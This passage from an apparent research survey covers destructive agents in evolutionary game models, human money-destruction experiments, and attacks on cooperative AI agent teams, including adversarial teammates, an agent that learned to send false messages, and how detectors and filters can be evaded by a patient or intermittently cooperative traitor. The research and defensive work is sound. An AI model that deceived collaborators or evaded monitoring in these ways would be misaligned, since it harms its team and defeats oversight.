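In the example, the right-hand side is 2.6. If d were 0.6, it would be 3.4, the lone cooperator would get −0.4, and a population of jokers would last forever. Cooperators could still resist an occasional joker, but defectors would replace the cooperators and jokers would replace the defectors. Destruction can therefore bring cooperation back only when it is fairly mild. With r = 3, the cycle requires d to be below 0.5 in groups of five, or groups of fewer than six when d = 0.4.

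Arenas and colleagues also study very large populations in which agents occasionally switch type at random, which they call mutation. When mutation is rare, the population settles into a cycle of fixed size from almost any starting point. The cycle is larger when jokers do more damage. Once the mutation rate exceeds roughly 0.01, the cycle typically gives way to a steady mixture of all three types. Without mutation, the cycle never repeats exactly, because the population stays longer and longer near each extreme.

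### Does destruction promote cooperation?

The cycle in this model depends on the jokers' destructiveness. If d = 0, jokers merely abstain, and in a large population the cooperators die out. Other models produce cycles without destruction. In these, "loners", who stay out of the game and receive a small fixed payoff, can also give cooperators a chance to return. In both cases, staying out must yield a higher payoff than defecting once nobody cooperates. It does so for loners because of their fixed payoff, and for jokers because they push the defectors' payoff below zero. The jokers' cycle survives mutation, unlike the loners' cycle, which becomes a steady mixture.

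More cooperation doesn't necessarily increase welfare, though. In any group with at least one non-joker, the total payoff is r − 1 for each cooperator minus d for each joker. Without mutation, the joker model has a single rest point at which all three types are present. All three must earn the same payoff there, which is zero because jokers always earn zero.

With n = 5, r = 3 and d = 0.4, the rest point has about 8% cooperators, 51% defectors and 41% jokers. The cooperators add an average of 0.16 units per agent to the population's payoff, and the jokers destroy exactly that amount. Everyone earns zero, as they would under universal defection, so the rise in cooperators from 0 to 8% makes nobody better off.

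This rest point is unstable, so a population that cycles around it may do better on average. How much better depends on how long the cooperative phase lasts. Requejo, Camacho and colleagues (2012), in *Stability and robustness analysis of cooperation cycles driven by destructive agents*, simulated populations of 100 and 1,000 agents, again with n = 5, r = 3 and d = 0.4. They compared three rules for how strategies spread:

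- Under unconditional imitation, an agent compares itself with a randomly chosen agent and copies it if the other earned more.
- Under proportional update, the probability of copying increases with the difference in payoffs.
- Under a Moran process, successful agents are more likely to serve as models, but unsuccessful ones also have a chance.

Cycles appeared under all three rules. When mutation was very rare, almost everyone in the population had the same strategy nearly all the time. Under unconditional imitation, each strategy dominated about a third of the time. Under the Moran process, cooperators dominated nearly half the time if payoffs only weakly influenced which strategies spread, and about a quarter of the time if the influence was stronger. Higher mutation rates favoured defectors under every rule.

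These shares give a rough estimate of welfare. An agent earns 2 when everyone cooperates and 0 when everyone defects or everyone is a joker. The average payoff is therefore about 0.5 if cooperators dominate a quarter of the time, about 0.67 if they dominate a third of the time, and about 1 if they dominate half the time. Under permanent defection it would be zero, so in these simulations jokers raise average welfare as well as cooperation.

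But the gain depends on the assumption that jokers can damage only agents who take part in the public good, which leaves a population of only jokers no worse off than one of only defectors. If jokers also damaged one another or destroyed agents' private property, the losses during their phase of the cycle could cancel the gains from the cooperative phase. Even under the original assumption, 0.67 is far below the 2 units that lasting cooperation would bring.

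### Extensions of the joker model

In *Chimera states in a network-organized public goods game with destructive agents*, Kouvaris, Requejo and colleagues (2016) connect 1,000 large populations in a ring, so that each population's mix of strategies influences those of its neighbours. Bursts of cooperation sometimes occur everywhere at once. In other cases, the ring splits into regions that cycle in step and regions that cycle irregularly. A small change in the damage each joker does can switch the ring abruptly from one pattern to the other, and reversing the change doesn't immediately switch it back, so for some levels of damage the pattern depends on the ring's history.

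The joker effect can also disappear when some agents are generous. *Constructive agents nullify the ability of destructive agents to foster cooperation* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2024) adds agents who give extra benefits to cooperators and defectors alike. The cycle continues if these benefits are smaller than the jokers' damage, but jokers can no longer sustain cooperation if the benefits are larger. This is probably because defectors then earn more than zero even without cooperators, so jokers can't displace them. The loss of cooperation need not make the population poorer, since constructive agents also provide benefits.

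*How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) studies a related cycle of strategies in a political setting. Its three strategies include "disruptors" and a public that doesn't defend institutions and penalises those who do. The closest precedent for this public is a loner who punishes contributors. In earlier models that allowed such punishment, it kept cooperators from replacing loners. Harm can therefore either block or help the return of cooperation, depending on who is harmed.

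More cooperation can also come with lower welfare in models without jokers. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) compares cooperators who give up some of their payoff to punish defectors with cooperators who do so to reward other cooperators. In its prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator who meets a defector gets −1 and the defector gets 2. If the cooperator then gives up 1 to reduce the defector's payoff by 3, their combined payoff falls from 1 to −3. Punishment usually produced more cooperation than reward did, but less welfare. Welfare usually fell further when punishment reduced the defector's payoff by more while the punisher gave up the same amount.

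Han and colleagues found a similar conflict when an outside institution punished defectors and its spending counted against welfare. When the institution could take 3 units from defectors for each unit it spent, welfare was highest at a penalty of about 1.6, with roughly 80% of agents cooperating. Larger penalties raised cooperation further but lowered welfare.

*Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) notes that models of outside intervention have largely overlooked welfare, and analyses which incentives maximise it. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) points out that stable outcomes with similar levels of cooperation can differ substantially in welfare once the costs of maintaining cooperation are included.

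## Laboratory experiments on people who destroy others' money

In evolutionary models, agents that harm others at a loss to themselves can spread under certain conditions. Since about 2000, economists have tested whether people behave this way by giving them money and a chance to destroy someone else's. Many people take that chance, but how many depends heavily on whether they can hide what they did, whether they feel threatened and whom they can hurt.

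### The joy-of-destruction game

In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) had 40 students at Tilburg University rate magazine advertisements for money. They paired the students anonymously and kept the pairs together for eight or ten rounds. At the end of each round, each student could destroy up to €0.80 of the other's earnings. Destroying money was free, and the student who did it got nothing in return.

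The game removed the usual motives for hurting someone. Nobody profited from destroying money, so greed can't explain it, and in the first round nobody had anything to avenge. The amount of work was random, so both students could expect to earn the same, and neither knew of any inequality to correct. Students with little work could guess that their partners had probably earned more, but they didn't destroy noticeably more than others.

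In the open version of the game, victims saw what their partners had done. In the hidden version, a random draw also destroyed between zero and €1.60, and victims saw only their total loss. A loss above €1.60 therefore proved that the partner was partly responsible. The risk of exposure was 1 in 17 for a student who destroyed €0.10 and 8 in 17 for one who destroyed the full €0.80.

Students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions in the open version and 39.4% in the hidden version. Destruction soon faded in the open version but not in the hidden one, and it rose sharply in the last round of both. Abbink and Sadrieh conclude that fear of retaliation rather than kindness restrained the students whose acts were visible. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 20 pairs in total.

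Fear of retaliation can't be the only restraint, though. In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2009) had people play just once, so victims could not retaliate. Each unit a player spent destroyed five of the other player's, the same price as in the opening example, where only an agent with a spite weight above 0.2 pays. In the open version 10% of participants paid, and in the hidden version 25.8% did.

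A spite weight alone doesn't explain this increase. If chance destroys the other player's money a third of the time anyway, paying to destroy it does a third less damage on average, so the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and fewer people should pay. More people paid, which suggests that many had held back because of how the act would look to others or to themselves.

### Malice or fear

Some people destroy another player's money because they expect that player to destroy theirs. In *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, a review of joy-of-destruction experiments, Jeon and Mago (2026) report that 56.3% of those who destroyed money in the hidden version of Abbink and Herrmann's experiment expected the other player to destroy theirs, compared with 85.7% in the open version. So about 11% of all participants in the hidden version, and between 1% and 2% in the open version, destroyed money without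 expecting to lose their own.

In this game, both players choose at the same time, so a player can't protect their own money by destroying the other's. Players who expected an attack may have felt entitled to retaliate in advance. Some may also have said they expected one to excuse a choice they would have made anyway.

*Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) describes a "first-strike" game in which attacking does offer protection. Two players earn money over many rounds, and either can pay to "deactivate" the other. The victim loses all past earnings, earns much less from then on and can't strike back. According to Jeon and Mago, the destruction rate was 77.8% when both players could strike and zero when only one could. Most strikes came in the first round, and pairs who did not strike then were much less likely to do so later. Abbink and de Haan found that players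 did not attack out of pure nastiness, but strongly feared that others would.

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi found similar results in 2013 with a simpler game. Two people had 1,500 yen each. The first to press a button paid 100 yen to destroy 1,000 yen of the other's money and prevent the other from retaliating. Almost half of the participants pressed the button when both could, but only 1 in 26 did when the other person had no button.

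A selfish player who is sure of being faster should press if the chance of an attack seems to be above 10%, because the expected loss is then larger than the 100 yen it costs to press. Almost nobody attacks without a threat, so malice alone is too rare to justify pressing. But if enough people press out of fear, the risk of an attack becomes high enough to justify it.

*Preemptive strike*, the report of that experiment, also describes a version in which players could pay for a defence instead of striking. Jeon and Mago note that most of those who had previously chosen to strike switched to the defence, which malicious players would have had no reason to do.

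*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) repeated the two-sided game with 176 Japanese students and reduced the damage to 500 yen. The smaller damage raises the selfish player's threshold to 20%, and the attack rate was 19.3%. The lower rate fits the fear explanation but doesn't prove it, because smaller damage also makes an attack less attractive to a spiteful player. People who had nothing to fear almost never attacked, which is better evidence for the fear explanation.

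Other one-sided games have produced more destruction. Jeon and Mago cite a rate of 15.5% from Kessler, Ruiz-Martos and Skuse (2012). They also report about 11% from their own online experiment with Chowdhury, in which Americans could reduce a stranger's income for free. An agent with lexicographic spite would always do so, so almost nine in ten participants either lacked even this mild form of spite or had scruples that outweighed it. Destruction may have been more common in this experiment than in one-sided first-strike games partly because attackers in those games had to pay.

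### How often people destroy

*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies in which a total of 24,086 participants could lower someone else's income with no prospect of financial gain. On average, participants did so in about 30% of opportunities and destroyed 20% of the maximum possible amount. The rate varied widely between games.

| Game | What players can do | Share of opportunities used |
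|---|---|---|
| Vendetta | Take turns stealing from each other at a cost | 60% |
| Contest | Sabotage a rival or under-report the rival's score | 48% |
| First-strike and mobbing | Disable an opponent or gang up on a group member | 39% |
| Joy of destruction | Destroy the income of someone with an equal endowment | 34% |
| Allocation | Choose a split that leaves someone else with less | 25% |
| Money burning | Destroy income where incomes may be unequal | 23% |
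| Social dilemma with counter-punishment | Punish group members, who can punish back | 14% |

The 30% average isn't the share of people who are spiteful, because many vendetta players are taking revenge and many players who strike first are afraid. In Zizzo and Oswald's (2001) original money-burning game, some participants received a gift they hadn't earned, and those who had lost out most were the most likely to burn others' money. They may have wanted a fairer distribution rather than harm for its own sake.

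People are also more destructive when they share responsibility. In *Nastiness in Groups*, Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues studied more than 10,000 students, adolescents and adults. Jeon and Mago report that destruction rose from roughly 4% when people decided alone to 13% when they decided as part of a group. They attribute this to diffused responsibility, since nobody can trace the harm to one member. Destruction fell markedly when others could observe the choice or when members had to justify it to one another.

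Hardship can matter as much as the ability to hide one's actions. Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2014) ran a costly joy-of-destruction game with livestock herders in southern Namibia. Jeon and Mago report that 40% of herders from areas with poor grazing destroyed money, compared with 23.3% of those from better areas. Among herders who didn't expect an attack, the rates were 22% and 7%, so fear of attack doesn't fully explain the difference. The areas were similar in politics and culture, but the herders hadn't been randomly assigned to them, so the comparison can't show that scarcity caused the difference.

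Group membership also raises destruction, but only where the groups are already hostile. In a 2018 experiment in eastern Slovakia, adolescents were more than twice as likely to copy a destructive peer if the victim belonged to the Roma minority. When their peers were peaceful, they hardly discriminated. When the Japanese experimenters divided students by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, the students attacked both groups at the same rate, 19.3%.

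### Punishing cooperators and users of language models

In some versions of the public goods game, members can pay to reduce one another's earnings after everyone has contributed. People usually use this punishment to discipline free riders, but some punish members who contributed as much as they did or more. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) called this "antisocial punishment" and compared it across 16 cities using the same game.

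In some cities, including Athens and Muscat, participants punished high contributors about as much as low ones. In others, including Boston and Melbourne, they punished low contributors almost exclusively. Punishment of high contributors, called antisocial punishment, was more common in countries where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak.

This punishment can be very expensive for a group. In Herrmann and colleagues' game, each unit that a member contributed raised the group's total earnings by 0.6 units. Each unit spent on punishment took 3 from the target, so the group lost 4 in total. One unit of punishment therefore wiped out the gain from almost 7 units of contributions. In some cities, antisocial punishment was strong enough to stop punishment from raising contributions at all.

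The motive for punishment is often unclear. Someone who punishes an average contributor may be spiteful or may hope that the target will contribute more next time. Karakostas and colleagues left out games with a single round of punishment for this reason. Punishers may also be taking revenge for earlier punishment. Jeon and Mago cite research that treats punishing cooperators as a way to gain status.

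A recent experiment shows how strongly the choice of victim can matter. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) first had workers count emojis in five pictures. Some workers could click a button to see a language model's answer, which was always correct. The experimenters then gave 491 participants in Britain 40 pence each and told them how often various workers had used the model. These workers had all solved every task and earned a £1 bonus. Participants could destroy five pence of a worker's bonus for each penny they spent.

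On average, participants destroyed about 10% of the bonus of workers who had no access to the model and 36% of the bonus of those who had used it for every task. The amount rose with each additional use. All the workers had earned the same bonus, so a general wish to make others poorer would have affected them equally. The difference reflects disapproval of how they earned the money. The 10% is at most an estimate of how much participants would destroy without that disapproval.

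Participants destroyed 11.5% of the bonus of workers who reported that they hadn't used the model, compared with 9.7% when the experimenters had directly observed that workers hadn't used it. Niszczota and Grützner suggest that participants suspected some workers of lying.

### From a laboratory act to a stable preference

The stakes in these experiments are usually small. A participant who destroyed 36% of a worker's bonus gave up about 7 pence, and only one of each participant's 13 decisions counted, so the expected sacrifice was about half a penny per decision. Jeon and Mago report that Masclet and Rebière (2023) compared real with hypothetical payments and found that real money slightly reduced destruction but left its overall pattern unchanged. This shows that people don't destroy merely because the money is imaginary, but not what they would do if it cost them a week's wages.

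Participants may also destroy money because they think the experimenter expects it, or because they have little else to do. Müller, Schwieren and Spitzer (2022) found that adding a parallel activity significantly reduced destruction, which suggests that boredom contributes. But Abbink and Sadrieh's students had plenty of advertisements to rate and still destroyed money often when they could hide what they had done.

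Differences between versions of a game are more reliable than the rates themselves, because participants' wish to do something rather than nothing should be equally strong in the open and hidden versions. But the design can still suggest an answer. In the language-model experiment, each participant saw workers at every level of use from zero to five, which may have encouraged participants to scale the punishment to the level of use. Karakostas and colleagues also found more destruction in studies that, like this one, asked participants to decide in advance for many possible cases.

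It's even harder to infer a lasting trait from a single choice. People destroy more when they can hide what they did, which wouldn't happen if a fixed spite weight alone determined their behaviour. In Namibia, 16% of the herders who destroyed money also made above-median contributions to a public good. Research on personality has produced mixed results. Lohmann and colleagues (2023) followed Chinese students through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and found that those with more exposure to the virus became more antisocial. The experiments therefore measure how people act in a particular situation much better than how spiteful they are in general.

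There is little evidence that laboratory experiments exaggerate how often people destroy others' money. Karakostas and colleagues found that destruction was about 15 percentage points more frequent in field experiments than in the laboratory, after accounting for other differences. They also found no evidence that journals favour studies with more destruction. But in field experiments, too, researchers give people money and a way to destroy it, so these results don't show how often people look for such opportunities themselves.

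### What lowers destruction

Making acts visible reduced destruction in both of the original joy-of-destruction experiments, but results across the wider literature are less clear. Karakostas and colleagues found about 15 percentage points less destruction when people other than the victim could observe it, but this estimate rests on four observations and is only marginally significant. They found no effect when only the victim could see who was responsible. Their comparison mixes many kinds of games, so it is weaker evidence than experiments that change only visibility.

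Vorlaufer (2019) varied how anonymous participants were to the experimenter in a study of 480 people in rural Namibia. Jeon and Mago report that 15.8% destroyed money when they had to tell the experimenter their choice in person, compared with 29.8% when they were anonymous only to other participants. The rate was 19.4% when they were also anonymous to the experimenter, so less anonymity doesn't always mean less destruction.

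How experimenters describe the choice can matter more. Müller and colleagues almost eliminated destruction by presenting it as a reduction in the group's common property instead of a purchase that harmed someone else. In an experiment by Blackwell and Diamond (2017), 22% of participants destroyed money when they had no prior contact, but nobody did after hugging. In another experiment, reminding people of religion made them more generous but no less destructive.

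Fair procedures also reduce destruction. In joy-of-destruction and money-burning games, Karakostas and colleagues found that destruction was about 9 percentage points less frequent when everyone had an equal endowment or earned the same return on effort. Gangadharan, Grossman and Vecci (2021) found that people with low incomes destroyed less when they had a chance to move up, especially through effort.

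When people harm others out of fear, preventing it requires making a first strike less tempting. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) added weapons to the first-strike game. A player with more weapons could disable the other, while a strike between equals disabled both. Strikes became much more common when one player started with an advantage that the other couldn't match, and less common when the players earned their money by trading with each other. Strikes were also much rarer when players couldn't see how many weapons the other had. This kind of secrecy makes an attack riskier because the attacker doesn't know what the other player could do in return, unlike secrecy about what people have done, which protects attackers.

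## Experiments with harmful teammates in trained agent teams

In experiments with trained teams of AI agents, researchers make one member harmful, measure how much the others lose and test ways to protect them. Unlike laboratory experiments with people, who decide for themselves whether to do harm, these experiments show what a harmful agent can do but not whether agents would become harmful unprompted.

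### How a team learns and how one member turns against it

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents receive the same reward, so each learns to do whatever helps the team. During training they can usually share everything they know, but afterwards each has to act only on what it can see. A common test is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which each agent controls one unit in a small battle against an army run by the video game StarCraft II.

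An agent's policy is the rule it has learned for choosing actions. The team's policies maximise the expected value of

r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + …

where r_t is the team's reward at step t, and γ, which is slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. To create a harmful teammate, researchers usually freeze everyone else's policy and train one agent to minimise the same sum. Game theorists would call this agent malicious, though papers in this field mostly say "adversarial" or "Byzantine".

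Because the other agents no longer change, the harmful agent can treat them as part of its environment and faces an ordinary learning problem. This makes the damage easy to measure, but it favours the attacker, which can train indefinitely against teammates that never adapt.

### What one harmful teammate can do

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a team of five units, two Stalkers and three Zealots, against an identical army. The trained team won 99.8% of its games, with an average reward of 20. When one Stalker acted to minimise the team's reward, the team lost all 500 games and its reward fell to 9.4. An attacker who only falsified what the Stalker saw did almost as much damage as one who controlled it.

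Most of this loss would have occurred without malice. When the Stalker acted at random, the team won only 3.4% of its games and its reward fell to 11.1, a drop 84% as large as the one the malicious Stalker caused. The two armies were evenly matched, so one useless member was nearly enough to decide the game.

The malicious Stalker left its team at the start and hid until the others were almost defeated, then walked towards the enemy to die. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes similar behaviour, in which the hidden agent's actions also led its teammates into bad decisions. Teams trained in the standard way are still vulnerable. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), feeding false observations to one Stalker in the same battle also sharply reduced the team's reward and win rate.

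A harmful agent can do more damage if it learns to steer its teammates. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, gave the harmful agent an extra reward for pushing the others towards choices that are bad in combination. In a battle of ten units against eleven, the harmful agent split its team so that some members arrived late and the rest spread their fire over many enemies. The method did more damage than earlier ones in 10 of 12 simulated tasks.

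Li and colleagues also tested their new attack method on ten small robots that had learned to gather in one place. With earlier methods, the harmful robot drove away and the other nine gathered as usual, but with the new method it drew a loyal robot away to join it. That is a modest effect on a team of ten, but the attacker had no access to the other robots' programs and could only move around among them.

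### Lies that serve the liar

Agents can also learn to mislead others without any reward for doing harm. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained teams whose members exchange messages, then replaced one member with an agent trained to maximise only its own reward. They used three tasks. In two, six agents earn rewards for visiting unvisited parts of an area. In the third, 16 agents have to reach their assigned goals without blocking one another. The table shows the average reward per agent, first for the other agents and then for the selfish one.

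| Task | Fully cooperative team | Selfish agent can't send messages | Selfish agent can send messages | After the others retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering an area | 67.1 | 58.6 / 45.5 | 45.6 / 103.7 | 60.8 / 32.9 |
| Covering one side of a divided area | 52.9 | 47.5 / 27.6 | 34.8 / 90.9 | 50.8 / 10.4 |
| Reaching goals | 29.1 | 28.0 / 17.8 | 8.9 / 37.7 | 27.1 / 5.6 |

Blumenkamp and Prorok decoded the messages and found that the cooperative agents reported truthfully where they had been, while the selfish agent sent false reports. In the two coverage tasks, lying mainly transferred reward from the other agents to the liar. In the first, for example, the liar gained 58 units from being able to send messages, and the other five agents lost 65 between them. In the third task, the liar gained about 20 units and the other 15 agents lost about 287 between them, or about 14 units for each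 unit the liar gained.

Lying helped the selfish agent only when agents competed for something. When they had separate areas to cover, its ability to send messages made no difference. The lies also stopped working once the other agents had retrained alongside the liar, which then received less reward than it had without messages. Blumenkamp and Prorok leave open what happens if both sides keep learning.

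### Training with attackers

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which the team trains while some of its members misbehave. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that most earlier versions disturb one agent at a time, so the team learns to rely on the other agents to compensate for the disturbed one. Their Wolfpack attack overrides one agent's action at a critical moment and then, for the next few steps, overrides the actions of the teammates that respond. Their defence, WALL, trains the team under this attack.

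The experiments compared seven ways of training a team on six StarCraft maps, with attackers the teams had not met in training. The table gives average win rates in per cent.

| Training | No attack | Random disturbances | Attacks on single agents | Wolfpack attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (QMIX) | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| With random disturbances | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| With one adapting attacker (RARL) | 92.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
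| With several adapting attackers (RAP) | 94.7 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| With a penalty for overreacting to small disturbances (ERNIE) | 99.1 | 82.7 | 76.0 | 50.5 |
| With a varied, evolving set of attackers (ROMANCE) | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| With Wolfpack attacks (WALL) | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

In the first column, where no teammate is harmful, RARL lowered performance by about 6 percentage points and RAP by about 4, though results varied a lot between training runs. WALL caused no measurable drop. A team can therefore become more robust without getting worse at its ordinary task, at least in battles that it already wins almost every time.

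Training against sophisticated attackers doesn't guarantee protection against different ones. ROMANCE won 87.5% of games against the kind of attack it had trained for but only 59.1% against Wolfpack, and training with random disturbances did slightly better against Wolfpack. WALL is the exception, since it also did best against the two kinds of attack it hadn't trained for. But all these attackers override actions for only a few steps at a time, so the experiment doesn't test a teammate that is always harmful.

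Training against stronger attackers helps a team only up to a point. On a map with eight units, WALL worked best when the attack extended to three responding teammates, and the team learned less well when it extended to four. A harmful partner can also make a cooperative task impossible by refusing to do its part, which leaves the team nothing useful to learn. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that several research groups ran into this problem, known as self-sabotage. Some groups limit what the attacker can do, while others mix in situations from ordinary play.

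### Beliefs about who is harmful

A team may cooperate too little if it always prepares for betrayal, but it is easy to exploit if it never does. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, let agents adjust their caution to the evidence. In a Bayesian game, players are uncertain about one another's types, which here are loyal and harmful. Each agent's type is drawn at random at the start of an episode and stays fixed until it ends.

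Let θ be a list of who is harmful, and let H be everything an agent has seen and done so far. The agent's belief p(θ | H) is the probability it gives to each possible list. V_θ is the team's expected future reward if θ is true, π is the loyal agents' policy and π̂ is the harmful agent's. The objective is

max over π of Σ_θ p(θ | H) · [min over π̂ of V_θ]

The loyal agents choose the policy with the highest expected reward, given their current beliefs and assuming that any harmful agent does as much damage as it can.

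The solution is an "ex interim robust Markov perfect Bayesian equilibrium", in which agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and always choose the best policy for those beliefs. Li and colleagues prove that one exists when the numbers of agents, states, observations and actions are finite, although the agents may have to choose some actions at random. They contrast it with the "ex ante" equilibrium that earlier methods implicitly sought, in which agents keep using the initial probabilities whatever they observe.

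Suppose there are four agents, there is a 50% chance that one of them is harmful, and each is equally likely to be the harmful one. A loyal agent then starts out assigning a probability of 1/7 to teammate A being harmful. If loyal agents retreat 10% of the time in a given situation and harmful ones 60% of the time, a retreat by A raises this probability to 1/2, and a second retreat raises it to 6/7.

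Suppose that relying on A earns 20 if A is loyal and nothing if A is harmful, while managing without A earns 12. Relying on A is better as long as the believed probability that A is harmful is below 40%. An agent that keeps using the initial probability of 1/7 always relies on A, while an agent that updates its belief stops after the first retreat. If A then acts as expected, the belief falls to 31% and cooperation resumes, so a false alarm reduces earnings only briefly.

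Applying Bayes' rule directly would require agents to know their teammates' policies. Li and colleagues instead train a neural network to estimate the beliefs from an agent's observations, using the true types, which are available during training. Half of the training episodes have no harmful agent and the rest have one. The harmful agent learns faster than the loyal agents, which keeps it close to a worst-case opponent throughout training.

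They tested the method in a two-agent coordination game, a task in which four agents collect food together, and a StarCraft battle of four units against three. After training, they froze the team and trained a new attacker against each member in turn. In all three settings, the team's reward stayed close to the maximum and matched the reward of a team that knew which agent was harmful. With no attacker, the method performed about as well as MAPPO, the standard method it builds on.

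In the StarCraft battle, agents without explicit beliefs sometimes mistook an advancing traitor for help and retreated, which left a weak teammate exposed. Agents with beliefs protected their weaker teammates and concentrated their fire. Part of the advantage may come from memory, because the belief network can remember earlier observations and the network that chooses actions cannot.

This result is compatible with the total defeat of the team that Lin and colleagues studied, because the loyal members of that team faced a larger army, while here three loyal units faced three enemies. The experiment shows that a team can avoid being misled by a traitor, which is easier than winning without the traitor's help.

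Li and colleagues also prove that, as time goes on, their equilibrium does at least as well as the ex ante one against a worst-case attacker. The proof assumes that beliefs converge to the truth, which requires harmful agents to behave differently from loyal ones. A patient adversary of the kind Hirota describes could act loyally until a betrayal would do the most damage, and in a short battle the team may have no time to recover.

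### Filtering messages

When agents communicate, a team can protect itself by giving less weight to suspicious messages. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021) describes a two-stage filter. The first stage estimates how likely each message is to be malicious, and the second tries to reconstruct what a suspicious message should have contained. According to the paper, a malicious sender can avoid detection by behaving cooperatively some of the time.

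*Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020) uses a statistical model to give each message a confidence weight. The paper compares this filter, in a six-agent team, with taking the median of the messages, a simple method related to the filtering rules that have proofs. The table gives the average score per cooperative agent on one of two measures.

| | No filter | Confidence weights | Median |
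|---|---|---|---|
| No liar | 12.0 | 11.7 | 8.5 |
| "Naive" liar | 5.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| "Omniscient" liar | 7.4 | 8.3 | not given |

Agents that don't communicate score 7.6. The median filter therefore removes most of the benefit of communication even when everyone is honest, because it discards useful differences between messages. Confidence weights barely lower an honest team's score and nearly cancel the damage from a naive liar. Against the better-informed liar, the team does only slightly better than it would without communication, so a filter's performance against an attacker that doesn't anticipate it is a poor guide to the protection it offers.

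### Detecting unexpected behaviour

A third approach is to predict what each teammate would do if it were loyal and flag it when its actions don't match. Lin and colleagues suggested this after presenting their attack but didn't test it. *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a detector that learns to classify agents as compliant or defective from sequences of their actions and rewards. A fixed rule is enough to detect simple offences, such as taking more than a quota.

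That detector relies on offenders breaking rules to earn more, so it may miss an agent that gives up reward to do harm. Rewards are even less informative in a fully cooperative team, where every agent receives the same reward. A sudden fall shows that something is wrong, but not which agent caused it.

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) combines evidence from actions and rewards for agents whose interests conflict. An agent compares another's actions with those it would expect from each type of agent it knows, and its own total reward with what it should have earned against that type. The reward check can expose a deceiver whose individual actions look normal. But the mechanism can't restore a type it has ruled out, so an early mistake is permanent.

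False accusations by a detector reduce the performance of a fully loyal team, and they accumulate quickly. If a detector wrongly flags each loyal agent in 1% of steps and its errors are independent, it would flag 87% of loyal agents at least once in a 200-step game. Keeping that share below 1% would require an error rate of about 0.005% per step, and a detector that strict would take longer to notice a real attacker. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the e-BH statistical procedure, which limits the expected share of accusations that are false.

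### Unfamiliar attackers, several attackers and larger teams

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on unfamiliar threats, with more than 82,000 experiments on simulated robot hands, drone swarms, traffic lights and power grids, covering 13 kinds of disturbance. Robustness to one kind often did not carry over to another. For example, a team that coped with disturbances to every agent's actions could fail when only one agent received false observations.

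Transfer is sometimes better than this. The Bayesian method also withstood false observations, although it hadn't been trained on them, perhaps because a deceived agent harms its team only through its actions. A rival method designed for false observations failed against harmful actions. A designer who doesn't know which kind of attack to expect therefore has more reason to train against harmful actions than against false observations alone.

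Li, Mao and colleagues also found that training choices not directly related to security make a large difference. Having all agents share one network, a common practice, can make a team less robust. Better settings improved ordinary performance by 53% on average and robustness by 35%, so part of the apparent trade-off between the two may come from poor tuning. But in these experiments, a disturbance aimed at one agent's actions took over only 20% of its behaviour, which is much milder than having a teammate that is harmful all the time. The link between good ordinary performance and robustness also weakened as the disturbances became stronger.

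There is much less evidence about teams with several permanently harmful agents. The Bayesian method assumes at most one. Its designers call the extension to several straightforward, but the number of possibilities grows quickly. A team of ten has 11 possible sets of harmful agents if at most one is harmful, and 1,024 if any number can be. Several harmful agents could also support one another's false messages, making each look more credible. In the WALL experiments, several agents misbehave at once, but only for a few steps.

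These defences have also been tested only on small teams. The Bayesian experiments used two to four agents, the message filter experiments used six, and the StarCraft tests of WALL used three to ten. WALL's win rate against Wolfpack was lowest, at 84%, on the eight-unit map, but it was 95% or more on two maps with larger teams, so team size alone doesn't explain the difference. None of these defences has a proven limit on the damage a given number of traitors can do.

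In most of these tests, the team also stops learning before the attacker starts. Blumenkamp and Prorok's retrained teams suggest that continued learning can help, and *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) studies defences that learn while the system is running. However, a patient attacker can exploit such learning by behaving in ways that teach the team the wrong lesson. Teams of language models face a different form of this problem because their members can argue with one another in ordinary language.

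## Experiments with language-model agents told to do harm

A language-model agent is a language model with written instructions that give it a role, such as programmer or negotiator. Several agents can work on a task together by reading one another's messages. In the standard experiment, researchers first run a group on problems with known answers. They then tell one or more members to mislead the rest and measure how far the group's score falls. These studies are easy to run because the harmful agent needs no special training, but the model's ability to carry out the instruction limits how effective the attack can be.

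### Liars in a debate

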